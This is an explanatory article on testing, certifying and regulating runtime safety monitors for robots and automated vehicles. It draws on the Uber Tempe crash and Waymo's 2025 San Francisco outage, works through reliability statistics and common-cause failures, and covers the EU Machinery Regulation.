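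Training the monitor, setting its threshold and running the final test each require separate data. Hodge and colleagues add that independent testers should verify a model before deployment. Testers who look at the results and then adjust the threshold need fresh data for the next test.

Recordings that resemble each other should be kept in the same set, not split at random. Dario and colleagues kept all images of each runway together, because a random split would have put nearly identical images into both training and validation. For a warehouse robot, neighbouring video frames should stay together, and perhaps all runs from the same shift or with the same kind of box.

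A monitor's false-alarm rate on new data can differ a lot from the rate its threshold was set for. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set every threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. On new runs, the rate was about 7% for the monitor of gripper movement, which was calibrated and tested on the same tasks. It was 26.5% for the monitor modelled on SAFE, which was tested on new tasks. The monitors differ in other ways too, so the new tasks may not explain the whole gap, but the 7% figure does not show how the gripper monitor would perform on new tasks.

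### A late alarm in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected her 5.6 s before the impact, according to METRO Magazine's summary of the findings, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 s before the crash. By then, the car could no longer avoid a collision.

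The car could still have braked to reduce the impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber had added "action suppression", which held back planned braking for one second in case of a false alarm. Streetsblog USA (2019) reports that the car alerted the test driver 0.2 s before the impact, but IEEE Spectrum reports that it did so when the suppression began. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking system.

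A rough calculation shows how much that second could affect the speed of impact. Suppose a car is travelling at 18 m/s, about 40 mph, and its brakes can slow it by 7 m/s² without delay. If it starts to brake 1.2 s before it would reach a person, it hits them at about 10 mph. If it waits one second longer, it hits them at about 37 mph. Uber's car was travelling at 39 mph on impact, according to the NTSB.

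The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. The operator looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 s before it, so a fallback that depended on her needed a much earlier alarm. A scoring rule that counts any alarm before a failure as a successful detection would have counted the car's alarm as one.

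### Too many requests in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power failure switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote team to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

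Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, observed from pictures of the scene that some stopped taxis had blocked others. Clearing such a jam can require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote team handles each car separately.

A test of a single car would probably have missed this problem. Suppose a remote team can answer 20 requests a minute. Hardly any cars wait when 15 requests arrive each minute, but if 40 arrive, the backlog reaches 200 after ten minutes, and the next car to ask waits another ten. Testers could find this limit by simulating the whole fleet during a disturbance that affects many cars at once, with a realistic number of people answering.

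Waymo responded with a software update that lets its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should improve availability, but it could increase the residual hazard if some of the requests had prevented a mistake. Waymo could check how often the remote team responded to recorded requests by telling the car to wait, and whether the updated software would have driven on in those cases.

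## What evidence would justify relying on a monitor as a safety function?

A monitor becomes a safety function when its failure would increase the risk to people, for instance if a designer leaves out a fence and relies on the monitor to stop the robot. The designer then needs evidence of how rarely the monitor fails. At PL d, a safety function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours.

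### How much testing does a rare failure take?

Suppose a robot runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur at random at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e^(−λT)*. At *λ* = 3/*T* this chance is about 5%, so testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*T*.

Supporting a claim that a monitor fails less than once in a million hours requires three million hours of operation without a failure. A single robot would have to run non-stop for 342 years to accumulate that many. If one failure occurs during testing, the total required rises to about 4.7 million hours. Robot studies usually cover far fewer hours.

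| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate it leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| 40 trials | 7% of trials |
| 3,000 trials | 0.1% of trials |
| 104 hours, the simulated flying time in *SOTER* | one in 35 hours |
| 5 million hours, or 1,000 robots for a year | one in 1.7 million hours |

The drone in *SOTER* crashed 34 times. A large fleet can collect the operating hours quickly, but only once the robots are in use, so something else has to protect people while the hours accumulate. The conditions also have to stay the same, and somebody has to notice every failure, including those that cause no accident, such as when the monitor fails to detect a person who then steps aside.

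Builders of ordinary safety functions avoid long tests by calculating the failure rate from data on mass-produced relays, encoders and processors, but nobody has comparable data for a newly trained network.

Testing the monitor separately is much quicker because the monitor only has to act when something dangerous happens (a demand), and testers can stage demands instead of waiting for them.

| Detection rate to be shown with 95% confidence | Demands needed without a miss |
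|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If a robot's controller causes a dangerous situation once every 1,000 hours, a monitor that catches 99.9% of them misses about one every million hours. Showing that catch rate with 95% confidence takes 2,995 staged situations without a miss, or about 250 hours of testing at five minutes each. The staged situations also have to resemble real ones, because thousands of tests with a dummy in good light are no evidence of how the monitor performs in low sun.

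### Failures that defeat both controller and monitor

Multiplying the controller's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate, as is commonly done, shows how often people would be in danger only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to what made the controller fail. Under that assumption, a controller that fails once in 1,000 hours and a monitor that misses 1% of those failures would put people in danger once in 100,000 hours.

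Suppose that 10% of the controller's failures come from a condition that also blinds the monitor, such as sun shining into a camera they share. The rate of undetected failures is then

*0.001 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.000109 per hour*,

or about 1.1 in 10,000 hours, eleven times the original estimate. The next table shows how often an undetected failure would occur for other values.

| Controller failures that also blind the monitor | Monitor misses 1% of the rest | Monitor misses 0.1% of the rest |
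|---|---|---|
| 0% | one in 100,000 hours | one in 1,000,000 hours |
| 1% | one in 50,000 hours | one in 91,000 hours |
| 10% | one in 9,200 hours | one in 9,900 hours |

When 10% of failures have shared causes, making the monitor ten times better in every other respect barely changes the result. Halving that share to 5% helps much more, giving one undetected failure in about 17,000 hours even with the weaker monitor. Adding a second sensor that works on a different principle may therefore help more than using a more accurate network.

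The first calculation is wrong because its 1% miss rate came from failures other than this controller's own, of which the monitor misses 10.9%. Testers could discover this by replaying recordings of the controller failing, but at one failure per 1,000 hours, collecting 299 failures would take about 299,000 hours.

Learned monitors seem especially prone to failing for the same reason as the policy they monitor. SAFE, for example, uses the policy's internal features, so if the policy fails to register a hand in the image, SAFE may have nothing to detect. An independently trained network can still miss the same things as the policy if both learned from similar images.

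### A monitor that might be perfect

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), Littlewood and Rushby offer a way to multiply that doesn't require the two channels to fail independently. Channel A is complex and fails on a share *p*_A of demands. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults at all, and *p*_B is the probability that it does have one. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. The argument goes as follows:

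1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it has a fault.
3. Whether B has a fault was settled before the demand arrived, so once *p*_A and *p*_B are known, A's failure on that demand gives no further information about it.
4. In the worst case, a faulty B fails every time A does. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

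If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the limit is one in 100,000. Simple multiplication gave the same figure, but here the 1% is the chance that the monitor is faulty, not the share of dangers it misses. Of a hundred such monitors, 99 would never fail and one might give no protection.

Justifying the value of *p*_B is the difficult part. Assessors' doubts about the two channels may also be linked, for instance if both channels rest on the same misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates are enough to calculate a conservative bound that accounts for this link. They also extend the analysis to monitors that intervene when nothing is wrong.

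A monitor that compares measured speed with 1.2 m/s is simple enough for the argument to apply, although engineers have to add random hardware failures separately. The specification also has to be right, because a monitor that uses the wrong wheel radius is faulty even if its code is flawless. For a neural network known to miss some people, *p*_B is 1, so its developers can't use the formula to claim any credit for the monitor and need the statistical evidence described above instead.

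### A small certified core

Since simple components are much easier to verify, designers usually keep the certified part of a robot small. Learned monitors work outside it and may make the robot more cautious, but can't relax a certified limit. For speed, the rule can be

*permitted speed = the lower of the certified limit and the monitor's limit*.

A learned monitor that detects fog can slow a warehouse robot from its certified limit of 1.2 m/s to 0.6 m/s. If a fault makes the monitor allow 3 m/s, the limit stays at 1.2 m/s. An assessor has to verify the brakes and the comparison that selects the lower limit, but not the monitor's network.

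This works only if the extra caution is safe. A needless stop can topple a humanoid or leave a vehicle stopped in a junction, so the learned monitor should be able to request only fallbacks that the assessment covered. People may also come to depend on the extra caution. If a robot has slowed down early for its co-workers for a year, they may start to walk closer to it, and a missed detection then becomes more dangerous than the designer assumed.

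A monitor can also restrict a complex function instead of replacing it. In their analysis for the aircraft manufacturer Volocopter, Torens and colleagues describe a system that warns a pilot about other aircraft and proposes ways to avoid them. The monitor compares the positions that other aircraft broadcast with readings from the aircraft's own sensor. If the readings don't confirm a position, the monitor can suppress warnings or limit the proposals to only vertical or only horizontal manoeuvres. The system needs no separate fallback because it only supplements what the pilot sees in clear weather.

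### What if a hazard has no simple check?

Keeping the certified part small leaves a gap when only a camera can reveal the hazard, such as a box left half over the edge of a shelf above a walkway or a kitchen knife in the gripper. If learned monitors may only add caution and receive no credit, the safety assessment includes no protection against such hazards.

One response is to remove the hazard. A raised lip along the shelf keeps boxes from falling, and a certified scanner can stop the arm whenever somebody enters the walkway below. Neither requires the robot to interpret images. However, these measures take up space or reduce working time, and somebody has to anticipate the hazard first.

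Designers can also replace a difficult check with a cruder one. A robot that stops for anything within a metre doesn't need to recognise people, so a laser scanner is sufficient, although the robot will also stop for many harmless boxes. This approach works less well for dangerous tools, because the robot would have to treat every object in its gripper as a knife.

The remaining option is to make the learned monitor a safety function but claim lower reliability for it. If other measures reduce dangerous situations to one in 100,000 hours, the monitor has to catch only 90% of them to reach one missed situation in a million hours. Testers could support that claim with 29 realistic demands and no misses. Even this claim fails if more than 10% of the dangerous situations also blind the monitor. Where none of these options is enough, the robot shouldn't do the task near people.

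### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will soon treat some learned safety functions separately. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, and IBF Solutions lists the corrected dates. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, manufacturers will at no point be able to choose between the old and new rules. The Regulation covers industrial and warehouse robots but largely leaves cars and aircraft to other laws.

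The Regulation's list of higher-risk products includes machine-learning safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and machines with such systems built in, though in those machines only the system itself needs the special procedure. According to the European Parliament's summary, third-party assessment is compulsory for these products. If a third party has already assessed a component sold separately, a robot manufacturer doesn't need another such assessment just for building it in.

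Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in the warehouse, but it's less clear whether it covers one whose parameters are fixed before delivery. The introductory text exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to describe a fixed network. But the exemption also requires that the software be programmed only to execute certain automated functions, and a trained network isn't programmed in the usual sense. The text also gives dependence on data and opacity as reasons for the stricter treatment, and both apply to a fixed network.

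Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* concludes that fixed networks may count as self-evolving. Intertek sells assessments, so it has an interest in a broad reading, but manufacturers would be prudent to plan for one. The European Commission's guide to the Regulation could settle the question, but IBF Solutions reports that only draft chapters are available and that their content may change.

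A learned monitor that can only make the robot more cautious might not need third-party assessment, because the Regulation defines a safety function partly by the increase in risk if it fails. If the manufacturer's risk assessment did not count on the monitor to reduce risk, a monitor failure returns the risk to the level already accepted. A manufacturer who advertises the monitor as protection for workers would struggle to defend this reading.

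Annex III of the Regulation contains the safety requirements for the machine itself. Those most relevant to runtime monitoring are:

- A control system with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must not cause the machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could lead to a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
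- It must be possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine so that it remains inherently safe.

A position monitor can check the movement space directly. The task is harder to check, because a robot that puts a box half over a shelf edge is still doing its task of moving boxes. The ban on hazardous changes largely matches the strategy of not letting learned monitors relax a limit. It could also rule out some of the self-adjusting alarm thresholds described earlier, because a threshold that rises as a bearing wears out is a setting that the machine changes itself.

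### The 2026 amendment

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, as set out in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026). Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

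The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on quality management and monitoring products after sale. This monitoring matters for rare failures because only a fleet in use can collect millions of operating hours. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

The amendment also clarifies which AI systems are safety components under the AI Act. Systems used only for purposes such as quality control or performance optimisation don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A monitor that detects missed grasps so the robot can retry would probably not be a safety component, but one that keeps the gripper away from hands would be.

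In the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry representatives asked to delay third-party assessment of learned safety systems until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide had covered the topic. They warned that people might interpret some of the requirements differently. The European trade union confederation ETUC opposed the request. The July amendment contains no such delay, so third-party assessment is due to begin more than a year and a half before the new AI requirements must apply.

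### Standards for learned safety functions

Assessors also need technical criteria. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for the first class, the second needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. A neural-network person detector would probably belong to the second class at best. A technical report contains no binding requirements, so ISO and IEC began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, that is meant to supply them.

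In aviation, the standard practice ASTM F3269 describes how to arrange a monitor and a switch to keep a complex function within safe limits, much like the Simplex architecture. Torens and colleagues use the 2021 edition. Engineers who follow the standard still have to show that the monitor in their particular aircraft works.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more independent ones. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules on AI safety components.

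### Certifying the monitor's software

For air taxis that carry passengers, EASA expects fatal failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, so aviation also relies on rules for how engineers specify, write and check software. The rules have several levels, which are stricter when a failure would be more serious. If developers use redundant components that are dissimilar, they can apply a lower level to each, provided they account for causes of failure that the components share.

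Torens and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, CISPA and Volocopter, examined how a monitor affects the assurance levels required for certification. A monitor can lower the level required of the complex function it supervises, but engineers must develop the monitor to the highest level that function would have needed. Much of the certification work therefore remains, but it moves to a smaller program.

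Torens and colleagues generate their monitor from rules written in the language RTLola. Each requirement has a number that also appears beside the matching rule and in the generated code, so a reviewer can trace it through all three. Developers could either have the code generator approved as a trustworthy tool or review and test the generated code as if a person had written it. Torens and colleagues analysed the second option and concluded that such a monitor can be certified, but they left certification of the switch for future work.

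The printed example also shows why review is necessary. One rule calculates the largest acceptable error in the direction to another aircraft as

*arctan(370.4 / (distance − 370.4))*.

The printed code for that rule lacks the brackets, so it calculates *370.4 / distance − arctan(370.4)*. For an aircraft 10 km away, the rule gives 0.038 radians and the code gives −1.53. This may be a slip in preparing the paper, like the apparently reversed check mentioned earlier. But the paper relies on the compiler to ensure that the code matches the rules. A check that every requirement number is present would miss this error, which a test with one known distance would have revealed.

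### Updates and recertification

Statistical evidence applies only to the version of the robot that produced it. If a manufacturer updates the software of 1,000 robots every month, each version runs for about 417,000 hours. A month without failures then supports a claim of less than one failure in 139,000 hours, and the count restarts with the next update. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million hours every month would take about 7,200 robots. The manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by keeping the certified part unchanged when the learned policy changes, as long as the certified part doesn't depend on how the policy behaves.

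The EU Machinery Regulation requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change counts only if it also makes further protection necessary, either a guard or protective device that means changing the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

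Suppose a warehouse operator installs another supplier's policy, which swings the arm out over the aisle. If this requires a new light curtain and changes to the safety controller, the operator has to carry out a new assessment, but doesn't have to repeat tests on unaffected machinery in the same installation. An update that the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, and its risks belong in the original risk assessment.

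This definition can miss changes that matter for a learned monitor. After a policy update, an alarm threshold calibrated on the old policy may no longer give the intended error rate. But if the update requires no new guard, it might not count as substantial, even though the monitor's test results are out of date. Manufacturers should therefore recalibrate the monitor and repeat the staged hazards, then release the policy and monitor as a pair. They can also run the new monitor silently beside the old one for a few weeks and examine every case where they disagree.

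The Regulation requires a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems, it also requires data on the safety software's decisions to be kept, but only for one year after collection. If an investigator discovers that a monitor failed to detect people in orange vests 14 months earlier, the log will still show which version was running, but the data on its decisions may be gone.
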